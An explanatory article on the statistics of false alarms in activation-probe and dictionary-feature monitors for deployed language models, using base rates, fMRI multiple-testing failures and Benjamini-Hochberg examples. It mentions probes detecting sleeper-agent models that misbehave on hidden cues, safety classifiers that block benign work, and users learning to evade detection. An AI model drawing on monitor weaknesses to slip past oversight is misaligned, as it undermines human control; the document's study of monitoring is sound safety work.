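# False Alarm Rates in Feature-Based Monitoring of Deployed Language Models

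## What an alarm means when harm is rare

Feature-based monitoring is a way of supervising a deployed language model by measuring its internal computations. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next piece of text. Developers can use these numbers to compute a score for every conversation and raise an alarm when the score is high. They use such monitors to look for people seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks, and researchers are testing them on deceptive models and on agents that an attacker has hijacked. By early 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both published designs of this kind, and the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* described activation monitors as a deployed part of the safety systems around leading models.

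The main obstacle is that almost all traffic is harmless, so a monitor that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand can still produce far more false alarms than true ones. The right alarm threshold depends on this imbalance, how many signals the system monitors at once, and what happens to a person whose conversation triggers a false alarm.

### Probes, dictionary features and thresholds

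The simplest monitor of this kind is a probe, a small classifier that scores a model's activations for one property. To build one, researchers run texts with and without the property through the model and record the activations. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The training texts can be very simple. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, an early example, used little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. The resulting probes could detect when models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave on a hidden cue were about to do so.

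Probes also need little computation. Applying one to all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences against misuse. Running the model itself takes tens of billions. A developer can therefore score every token of every conversation and run many probes side by side.

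A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another source of signals. This separate network learns a large dictionary of features without labels and represents the model's activations using only a few of them at a time. People can often match a dictionary feature to a concept they can name. Someone who finds a feature that responds to malicious code, for example, can watch it directly instead of training a probe. A dictionary can hold many thousands of features, so it is tempting to watch a lot of them.

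Whatever signal a monitor uses, it needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Developers commonly set the threshold by scoring a calibration set of benign conversations kept out of training. If they will accept false alarms on one in a thousand benign conversations, they choose the score that only the top thousandth of the calibration set reaches. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used that rate, with thresholds that refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

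They must also choose the alarm unit, that is, whether a single alarm covers a token, a message, a conversation or a whole agent task. The false alarm rate depends heavily on this choice. If errors are independent, a monitor that flags 0.1% of benign messages will flag about 1% of benign ten-message conversations. A long agent task gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm.

### One day of alarms

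Take a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A single monitor scores each conversation once. It catches 80% of the harmful ones and raises an alarm on 0.1% of the benign ones. Rounded slightly, a day looks like this:

| | Harmful | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 10,000 | 10,080 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,920 |
| All | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

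All the basic rates come from this table. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here 100 in 10 million, or 0.001%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful conversations that raise an alarm, 80 out of 100. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign conversations that raise an alarm, 10,000 out of 9,999,900. The flag rate is the share of all conversations that raise an alarm, 0.1%. It is almost the same as the false alarm rate because nearly all conversations are benign. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 out of 10,080, or 0.8%.

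Recall and the false alarm rate each belong to a single column, so a developer can measure them on separate test sets of any size. Precision mixes the columns and depends on how much benign traffic there is. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations instead of 80, precision would rise only from 0.8% to 1%. Lowering the false alarm rate can improve precision much more. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could raise only 80 false alarms alongside its 80 true ones. That would require a false alarm rate of about 8 in a million, roughly 125 times lower than the one in the table.

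More generally, half the alarms are correct when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so 50% precision requires the ratio of recall to false alarm rate to be at least (1 − base rate)/base rate. At a base rate of 1%, that minimum is 99. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) proves the bound for any target precision *p* by multiplying this minimum by *p*/(1 − *p*), so 90% precision needs a ratio nine times as high as 50% does. Pollanen studies American courts that use risk scores to predict violent re-arrest, where the base rate is 2% to 5%. He puts the ratio that existing tools achieve at about 2 to 6, but 50% precision at a 3% base rate requires about 32. He also proves that rescaling the scores does not help, because any transformation that preserves their order leaves the available combinations of recall and false alarm rate unchanged. The monitor in the running example has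 a ratio of 800, but it needs 99,999 for half its alarms to be correct.

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach 66% precision. At 1 in 1,000, with records grouped into 100,000 events, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. One person might just manage to check them all, but Axelsson expected that the officer would soon learn to ignore the alarm. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested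 that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

### How rare is rare?

The base rate of harm varies widely with the kind of harm and with what each alarm covers, such as a message or a user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking. Counted by weekly users, the estimates are 0.07% and 0.15%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee an agent's unethical act from its earlier steps, assumes a much higher base rate of 8%, taken from the share of malicious queries in public chat logs. The paper describes this share as only a proxy for how often models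 themselves misbehave. It calculates that, at this base rate, 44% of alarms would be correct for a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate.

The table below applies the bound to these base rates and to the running example.

| Base rate | Ratio needed for 50% precision | Highest false alarm rate for that, at 80% recall | Precision at 80% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
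| 8% | 11.5 | 7% | 99% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.8% | 89% |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 0.04% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.008% | 7% |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 0.0008% | 0.8% |

The same monitor's alarms can be nearly always right or nearly always wrong, depending only on how common harm is in the traffic it monitors. The number of false alarms can also be large. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per message would produce about 2.5 million false alarms a day.

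Nobody knows the base rate exactly, because estimating it requires a detector, which also produces false alarms. In the running example, a developer who counted every alarm as real harm would overestimate the rate of harm a hundredfold. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can noticeably change the figures it publishes.

A monitor's false alarm rate depends on the traffic it sees, because some benign traffic is harder to classify than other benign traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of benign prompts from WildChat. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, which the paper filtered in the same way, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of benign prompts. When harm is very rare, doubling the false alarm rate roughly halves precision.

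### Why test results look better than alarms

Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful unit scores above a random benign one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless at a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports an agent monitor that had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

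AUROC mostly measures performance at false alarm rates that no large service could tolerate. As a rough model, suppose that the scores of harmful and benign conversations follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.99, about the level Anthropic reported for its sleeper-agent probes. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would catch 58% of harmful conversations. At 8 in a million, it would catch about 15%.

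When half of the cases in a test set are harmful, precision on the test is a poor guide to precision in use. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, makes this point about the flags a human moderator would see. In *PreAct-Bench*, Google's Gemma3-27B, used as a text monitor, missed only 14% of the unethical cases. Its precision was 35% at the assumed 8% base rate, but would be about 86% on a balanced test with the same error rates.

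Small test sets also can't reliably measure very low false alarm rates. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% in the same comparison, so it raised no false alarms, though it missed 31% of the unethical cases. But zero false alarms on a few hundred benign cases is consistent with either a false alarm rate of 1 in a million or one of 1 in 1,000. *SITO* accounts for this by computing precision from the pessimistic ends of its confidence intervals. By the usual rule of thumb, a developer would need about 375,000 independent benign conversations without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 8 in a million.

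### Watching 200 features at once

Suppose the service replaces its single monitor with 200 dictionary features, each with its own threshold and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and raises an alarm when any feature crosses its threshold. If the features are independent, a benign conversation triggers no alarm with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The other 18% of benign conversations, or 1.8 million a day, trigger at least one. Even if the features together caught every harmful conversation, only about 1 flagged conversation in 18,000 would be harmful.

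Real features overlap, so a chemistry student's question may activate features for toxins, solvents and laboratory equipment together. Benign traffic still produces 2 million threshold crossings a day, but the overlap concentrates them in fewer conversations, so fewer people set off an alarm. The minimum is 10,000 false alarms a day, which would occur if all 200 features always crossed their thresholds together and so acted as one. Precision would then be at most 1%.

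*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports results from text-based detectors on real conversations. A word list flagged 2.12% of users' messages, and the harassment category of a moderation classifier flagged 1.10%. They flagged the same message about ten times as often as chance predicts, so together they flagged 3.00% of messages rather than the 3.20% expected if they were independent. When both flagged a message, it was hostile to the assistant 35% of the time, compared with 8.1% when only the moderation classifier did. An alarm from both was therefore more reliable than one from the classifier alone. Still, nearly two-thirds of the messages that both flagged were false alarms, and detectors that respond to the same words tend to make the same mistakes.

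Requiring several features to fire at once can still produce many false alarms when a system monitors many features. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks people against 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person matches with probability 0.5%. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is about 3 in 10³⁵, but the chance of matching any 15 of the 1,000 is about 1 in 4,400, so a city of a million innocent people yields 226 false alerts. For the service with 200 independent features, requiring any two to fire would still flag 1.7% of benign conversations, and requiring any three would flag about 0.11%, roughly the single monitor's original rate. Under these rules, correlation increases false alarms, since features that move together also cross their thresholds together on harmless text. Requiring more features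 also lowers recall. Statisticians have procedures for many simultaneous tests that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of each test's error rate.

### What a false alarm costs

Low precision is tolerable if acting on an alarm does little damage. If acting on a correct alarm does an amount of good *B* and acting on a false one does an amount of harm *C*, acting on alarms is worthwhile when precision exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) calculates this threshold for monitors that interrupt a model when a step in its reasoning looks wrong. For one model, more than 70% of the interruptions could be mistaken and accuracy would still improve. Llama-3.1-8B was more easily thrown off by interruptions when its reasoning had been sound, and needed a precision of up to 59%. In the running example there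 are 125 false alarms for each true one, so any response must do at least 125 times as much good in a true case as harm in a false one. Passing the conversation to a slower and more accurate monitor, known as a cascade, can easily meet that test, but few responses that a user would notice can.

A triggered safeguard can leave the user with no answer or a worse one. When safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 trigger, some queries go to a weaker model. In June 2026 *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that these safeguards had lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected the update to help most with everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results. For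 the later Fable 5.1, however, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin around cyberattacks because the model had become more capable, and acknowledged that its classifiers would still block some benign work.

Human review takes time and involves some loss of privacy, since a stranger reads harmless conversations. At five minutes each, the 10,080 alarms in the running example would occupy about 105 people working eight-hour days, who would together find 80 harmful conversations. Review is practical when the flag rate is much lower. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in 2026 that OpenAI had run a monitor over tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions in five months, and that about 1,000 reached moderate severity and went to human reviewers. That is fewer than 1 in 10,000. The monitor judges text rather than activations, and many of the alerts came from staff who were testing it on purpose,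 so they are weak evidence of precision on ordinary work.

Account action does the most damage to a person wrongly accused, and the public figures on it are hard to interpret. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The January 2026 edition reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the preceding six months. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and only a small minority of banned users appeal. Some of the others were surely banned by mistake and left, so the reversals don't measure how many bans were wrong.

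## What brain imaging learned about testing thousands of places at once

Neuroscientists have dealt with the problem of running many tests at once for decades, because every brain scan involves thousands of them. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. It takes these measurements in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and a typical scan covers about 130,000 of them. Researchers usually test each voxel separately for a difference between two conditions, such as looking at photographs and resting, and mark the voxels whose p-value falls below a threshold. The p-value is the probability that a voxel with no real response would score at least as high by chance. At a threshold of 0.001, a scan with no real response anywhere would produce about 130 marked voxels.

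### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead fish. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. In a longer article on the same scan, Bennett and colleagues describe 48 photographs shown in 12 blocks of ten seconds, with 12 seconds of rest after each block. The scanner recorded 140 images in just under six minutes. The team compared the photograph blocks with the rest periods, using a threshold of 0.001 and ignoring any group of fewer than three voxels.

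Of the 8,064 voxels searched, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. On average, about eight would pass by chance. If the voxels were independent, 16 or more would pass less than 1% of the time. But neighbouring voxels share noise, and the team had also smoothed the images, as is standard, so false positives come in clumps and their number varies more than it would in independent tests.

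The team then repeated the analysis with two kinds of correction. One limited the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the search. The simplest such method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false positive among 8,064 voxels, each voxel would need a p-value below about 6 in a million. Bennett's team used a less strict method that accounts for the smoothness of the image. The other correction limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of marked voxels that are false positives. No voxel survived either correction, even when the team relaxed both limits to 25%.

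Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, repeated the demonstration with another dead salmon because the original team could no longer find its data. They showed the fish a flashing checkerboard in 20 ten-second trials. Clusters again appeared before correction and none survived it, although one would have if it had been slightly larger. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) reports similar results from a search for correlated activity between brain regions in four dead rats and seven live ones. A dead rat's brain appeared to contain a network of connections before correction, but almost none remained in the dead rats afterward.

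Taylor and colleagues complain that people often cite the salmon study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, when Bennett and colleagues used it to argue only that researchers should correct for the number of tests. Many researchers were not doing so. Bennett and colleagues found corrections in 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* and 60% of those in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected their results. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, in which 41% reported no formal correction.

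### When the correction assumes the wrong noise

A correction can also fail if it relies on a poor model of the noise. Many fMRI studies test clusters instead of single voxels, because a large group of moderately active voxels can reveal an effect that no single voxel could. The software keeps every voxel that passes a fairly lenient threshold, then tests whether any cluster of the remaining voxels is larger than noise would produce. The test requires an estimate of how closely the noise in one voxel resembles the noise in nearby voxels.

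Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested this step on scans of 396 healthy people who had rested in the scanner. They invented task timings, drew small groups of people at random, and analysed the scans as if the tasks had taken place. Because nobody had done a task, any effect they found was false. They ran 1.92 million such analyses with SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common fMRI packages, and counted how many produced at least one significant result. The rate should have been 5%, but it reached 60% for clusters built from voxels that passed a threshold of 0.01. A first threshold of 0.001 gave much better results, and the rate for tests of single voxels was at or below 5%.

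The packages modeled the similarity between voxels as falling off with distance along a bell curve. In real scans it falls off much more slowly, so noise forms larger clusters than the software predicted. Individual voxel scores mostly followed the theoretical distribution closely, so checking each test separately would not have revealed the error. A monitor that requires several features to fire at once could fail in the same way if its developer assumed the wrong correlations between them.

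Eklund's team got much better results with a permutation test, which makes few assumptions about the noise. To compare two groups, the test repeatedly shuffles people between them and records the largest cluster that appears each time. A cluster in the original data counts as significant only if it is larger than nearly all of those. This kept false positives at 5% in comparisons of two groups, but not always in tests of a single group, where the method flips the signs of people's results instead of shuffling people. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) traced the remaining errors largely to physiological noise. Scans from the Finnish city of Oulu were the hardest to correct, and reached the intended rate only after the researchers retrained their noise-removal software on scans from that site.

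The 2018 paper also found that the errors were relatively worse at strict thresholds. Lowering the permitted family-wise error rate from 5% to 1% should remove 80% of false positives. In 18,000 single-group analyses with standard FSL methods, it removed only about 31%. Monitors often need false alarm rates of 0.1% or lower, where an error in the assumed distribution can matter even more.

The share of the published literature affected was disputed. The journal version of the first study, *Cluster failure* (2016), expanded the test to 3 million analyses and seemed to imply that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, withdrew that implication and said that the results cast doubt on "a number of fMRI studies", particularly weakly significant findings. The journal at first declined to publish the correction because it concerned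 interpretation rather than fact, but later did so. In 2018 the team estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 studies had used the most problematic setting.

Critics thought even the corrected version overstated the problem. *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because they focused on the highest error rates, when typical rates were much lower. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argued that the failure was already well known and occurred only when the first threshold was lenient. The lenient threshold was the main problem, but when Eklund's team tested new task designs in 2018, the standard methods' error rates still exceeded 5% in some single-group analyses with the stricter threshold.

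### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Vul and colleagues (2009) identified an error in research on emotion and personality that correcting for multiple tests does not fix. Researchers would search the brain for voxels whose activity correlated with a trait, such as anxiety, and then report the average correlation in those voxels. As Bennett and colleagues explain, a voxel is more likely to be selected if noise raises its correlation, so the reported average is too high. Vul's team surveyed the researchers behind more than 50 papers, and over half acknowledged using this kind of analysis.

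The inflation can be large. With 16 participants, a voxel passes a two-sided threshold of 0.001 only if its correlation with the trait is at least about 0.74, positive or negative. Even if the trait had no connection with brain activity, every voxel that passed would appear to be strongly correlated with it. Researchers can avoid this by choosing voxels in one set of data and measuring the effect in another.

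Developers who select features for a monitor face the same problem. Suppose 1,000 candidate features all have a true false alarm rate of 0.1%, and a developer tests them on 10,000 benign conversations. Each feature should raise about ten false alarms, but about three of them will raise two or fewer by chance. If the developer keeps those three and reports the same test results, their reported false alarm rates will be at most a fifth of the true rate. Testing the three again on new conversations would remove this bias.

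Analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same data without any of them making an obvious mistake. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave about 70 research teams the same raw scans of 108 people doing a gambling task. Each team gave a yes-or-no answer to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) reports that no two teams analysed the data in the same way. The teams disagreed substantially on most of the hypotheses. Carp's *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds* (2012) had already produced 6,912 different analyses of a single experiment by varying ten steps of a typical analysis, with two to four common options for each.

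However, Taylor and colleagues point out that the teams agreed much more before they applied their thresholds. Most of their full maps had similar patterns and differed mainly in strength, so a region could fall just above one team's threshold and just below another's. Small changes in the data also changed the thresholded results. When Taylor's group removed participants one at a time from a group of 47, one removal cut the number of significant clusters by 25% and another raised it by 18%. They recommend showing results below the threshold in fainter colours instead of hiding them.

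Lists of alarms can mislead in the same way. Two versions of a monitor may rank conversations almost identically but flag noticeably different sets if many scores lie near the threshold. Developers who keep the scores can tell a small shift in scores from a real disagreement.

### The case against strict correction

Lieberman and Cunningham (2009) argued that efforts to prevent false positives were causing too many misses. Strict thresholds favour large effects, such as responses to sights and movements, over the subtler effects common in research on thought and emotion. They recommended a threshold of 0.005 with a minimum cluster size of ten voxels, which balanced false positives and misses reasonably well in their simulations. They also argued that false positives would disappear over time as other researchers failed to replicate them, whereas an effect missed by the first study may never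 be followed up.

Critics replied that such rules often produce clusters from pure noise. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations by Vul's team in which Lieberman and Cunningham's combination produced a cluster almost every time. Eklund and colleagues tested a stricter version, with a threshold of 0.001 and clusters of about the same size, on their resting scans. With all but one of the software tools they tried, 50% to 90% of analyses produced at least one false cluster. Bennett's team also objected that a fixed rule cannot suit every study, since researchers apply the same cutoffs whether they search 15,000 voxels or 45,000.

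The two sides were partly counting different errors. Lieberman and Cunningham cared about the share of findings that are false, while Eklund measured the chance of any false finding in a whole brain. An analysis that finds one false cluster and 20 real ones fails by the second measure but does well by the first. Bennett and colleagues accepted that limiting the family-wise error rate causes researchers to miss the most real effects, and suggested that controlling the false discovery rate might be a better compromise. They also thought a lenient threshold was acceptable if it was used only to choose a region for a later test on independent data.

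A cascade can use a lenient threshold in its first monitor for the same reason. The replication argument is much weaker when an alarm has immediate consequences. A false finding in a journal can be corrected years later, but closing a user's account by mistake harms the user right away.

### Dead salmons in language models

Researchers who study the inside of language models can also find patterns in models that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this using BERT, an early Google language model, with its trained weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the random network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations had p-values below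 0.05. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

The correlations in this example resemble the salmon's active voxels, and according to the paper, a standard correction for many tests should remove them. Probes are a harder case because their success can be real. A random network scrambles its input but does not erase it, so words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different activations. A probe can learn to tell these activations apart even though the network has no understanding of sentiment. Neither more data nor a stricter p-value will remove this result, because sentiment really is predictable from the activations.

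To separate what a model has learned from what its input already contained, the paper compares the trained model with many randomised copies. The researchers train the same kind of probe on each copy and count how many of these probes do at least as well as the one on the real model. With *B* copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 1%. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level.

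In a test on 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The researchers also used activations for place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The model's initial representation of the words already explained about 45% of the variation, and passing it through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%. The later layers of the trained model still did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographical information.

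Dictionary features have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of transformers with random weights. They still found features that appeared to match recognisable concepts, and an automated scoring method rated them about as interpretable as features from trained models. An SAE feature with a clear label may therefore reflect only regularities in the text, rather than anything the model has learned to compute.

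*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that correcting for many tests solves only the easy cases. Comparisons with random networks help when researchers mistake information in the input for the model's own computation. A third problem, which the paper considers more fundamental, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well, and a smaller p-value cannot show which is right. In the paper's example, a tiny network copies its input along two paths and responds if either copy is active. Removing either path leaves the behaviour unchanged, so an experimenter could conclude that the first path is responsible, or the second, or both. Only direct interventions on each path show that both contribute.

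These criticisms matter less for a monitor than for a scientific explanation. A probe that recognises harmful requests from the words alone may be useful if its recall and false alarm rate remain acceptable on real traffic. But if a probe does no better on the trained model than on a random copy, it is using little more than the text, and a text classifier might do the same job. Such a probe is also likely to confuse a question about how a poison harms the body with a request to make it, because the two share many words. A developer who wants to detect deception or hidden intentions has more reason to worry, since the monitor is supposed to detect something that isn't evident from the words.

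### How far the comparison holds

Like the analysis of a brain scan, a deployed monitor runs many correlated tests, but it repeats them on every conversation, so the choice of error rate matters more. The service in the earlier example monitors 200 features across 10 million conversations a day. If it limited the family-wise error rate to 5% within each conversation, it could still flag 500,000 benign conversations daily. To have a 95% chance of a day without false alarms, it would need a false alarm rate of about 5 per billion conversations. Confirming a rate that low would take about 600 million benign conversations without an alarm, or two months of traffic.

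On the other hand, operators have much more data than neuroscientists. Scanning is expensive, and before public data sharing, researchers had mostly tested their statistical methods on simulated noise. An operator can run the monitor, with all its features and rules, on millions of ordinary conversations and count the alarms. Like the permutation test, this method uses the correlations in the data instead of assuming them. At a false alarm rate of 8 in a million, 10 million benign conversations would produce about 80 alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 22%.

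But ordinary traffic includes some harmful conversations. In the running example, there are about 100 among 10 million. If the operator set the threshold so that only the 80 highest-scoring conversations exceeded it, many of those might be harmful, and the threshold would be stricter than intended. The operator therefore needs to check the highest-scoring conversations before treating the sample as benign. As with the Oulu scans, a threshold that works on one source of data may need adjusting for another.

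Operators can often check whether an alarm was correct by reading the flagged conversation. For example, a reader can usually tell whether the user asked for help with a weapon. Neuroscientists rarely have such a direct check and must rely on further experiments to confirm that a voxel responded to a photograph. Reading flagged conversations gives a direct estimate of precision, but it doesn't reveal harmful conversations that the monitor missed. It also works less well for deception, because a reader may not be able to tell from the text whether the model believed what it wrote.

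Finally, a brain scan produces a fixed set of tests, while a monitor keeps receiving new conversations. Operators can use the new traffic to check and adjust their thresholds, but old thresholds can become wrong as users' habits change and people seeking harmful help learn to avoid detection. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Bennett's team used to limit the false discovery rate, needs a complete batch of results because it ranks all the p-values before deciding which are significant. It suits a daily review queue, but not a monitor that must stop a harmful answer before the rest of the day's conversations arrive.

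## Controlling the share of false alarms across many features: a worked example

An operator who can wait until the end of the day can choose a threshold using the whole day's results. The service in the running example scores 10 million conversations a day on 200 features, which makes 2 billion tests. Each test compares one feature's score in one conversation with that feature's usual scores in benign traffic. About 100 of the conversations are harmful. To keep the share of alarms that are false to at most a tenth on average, the operator can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to determine how extreme a score must be to raise an alarm. The calculation is simple, but at this scale it requires an enormous amount of benign data.

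### Turning scores into p-values

Raw scores from different features aren't comparable, since a score of 3 may be routine for one feature and extreme for another. P-values put them on a common scale. The brain-imaging packages calculated theirs from an assumed model of the noise, which was sometimes wrong. A conformal p-value avoids such a model by ranking the new conversation among *n* benign conversations from a calibration set:

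p = (1 + number of benign conversations that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

With 999 benign examples, a score that four of them match or exceed has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new conversation is also benign and comes from the same kind of traffic, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. Its chance of a p-value of 0.005 or less is therefore at most 0.5%, however the scores are distributed. Bates, Candès and colleagues worked out how these p-values behave when someone tests many new cases against one calibration set in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021).

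### Two corrections on ten p-values

Suppose ten tests give the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest.

| Rank | P-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit (10% target) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.08 | no |
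| 9 | 0.70 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | no |

For a 5% chance of any false alarm, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/10 = 0.005, and two tests raise an alarm.

Benjamini-Hochberg gives each rank its own limit, equal to the target multiplied by the rank and divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit, here the one ranked fourth, and raises an alarm for that test and every test with a smaller p-value. The third test therefore raises an alarm even though its p-value is above its own limit.

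Benjamini-Hochberg chooses the most lenient cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false alarms within the target. At a cut-off of 0.04, at most 0.4 of ten benign tests would pass by chance on average. Four tests passed, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.4/4, or 10%. Raising the cut-off to 0.062 would add a fifth alarm and increase the estimate to 0.62/5, or 12.4%.

For independent tests with exact p-values, the false discovery rate equals the target multiplied by the share of tests that are benign, as Barber and Samworth (2026) note in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*. This rate is an average over many days, so with a 10% target, more than 10% of the alarms on a given day may be false. On a day with no harm, every alarm is false, but the chance of raising any is at most 10%.

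### The cut-off for a day of traffic

For the service's 2 billion tests, Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.05/2,000,000,000, or 2.5 in 100 billion.

The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off depends on how many alarms there are. Suppose that 80 harmful conversations each set off one feature, and call the cut-off *t*, the number of tests *m* and the target α. Nearly all the tests are benign, so about *mt* of them pass by chance, which makes 80 + *mt* alarms in total. The cut-off must equal α times the number of alarms divided by *m*, so

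*mt* = α(80 + *mt*), which gives *t* = 80α / ((1 − α)*m*)

With α at 10%, *mt* is 8.9 and *t* is about 4.4 in a billion. The day's 80 true alarms come with about nine false ones. This cut-off is nearly 180 times as lenient as Bonferroni's, but 225,000 times as strict as the 0.1% false alarm rate that each feature had before. The operator doesn't need to know the base rate, because they can roughly estimate how common detectable harm is from the number of alarms.

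The calculation makes the demanding assumption that the features still catch 80 harmful conversations at the new cut-off. In the bell-curve model from earlier, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 catches only about 0.7% of harmful conversations at a false alarm rate of 4.4 in a billion. To catch 80% at that rate, it would need an AUROC of about 0.999998. Fewer detections also make the cut-off stricter, so the features miss even more harmful conversations. Benjamini-Hochberg can choose a sensible threshold, but it can't make up for a monitor that separates harmful and benign conversations poorly.

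### Why the calibration set must be so large

The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), which a conversation receives when it scores higher than all *n* benign examples. To reach a p-value of 4.4 in a billion, the operator needs about 225 million benign examples, more than three weeks of the service's traffic. With Bonferroni, the operator would need 40 billion, or 11 years of traffic.

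With a smaller set of benign examples, Benjamini-Hochberg may raise no alarms. Suppose the operator has 100 million examples, so that the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 100 million. Benjamini-Hochberg raises alarms at that p-value only if at least 200 tests share it. Even if 80 harmful conversations outscored every example, about 20 benign tests would also do so by chance. The total would be only 100, so none of them would raise an alarm.

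Coarse scores create a similar limit. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked commercial language models to score emails for phishing and got only 10 or 11 distinct values. If many benign emails share the highest value, no email can have a very small p-value, however large the calibration set is.

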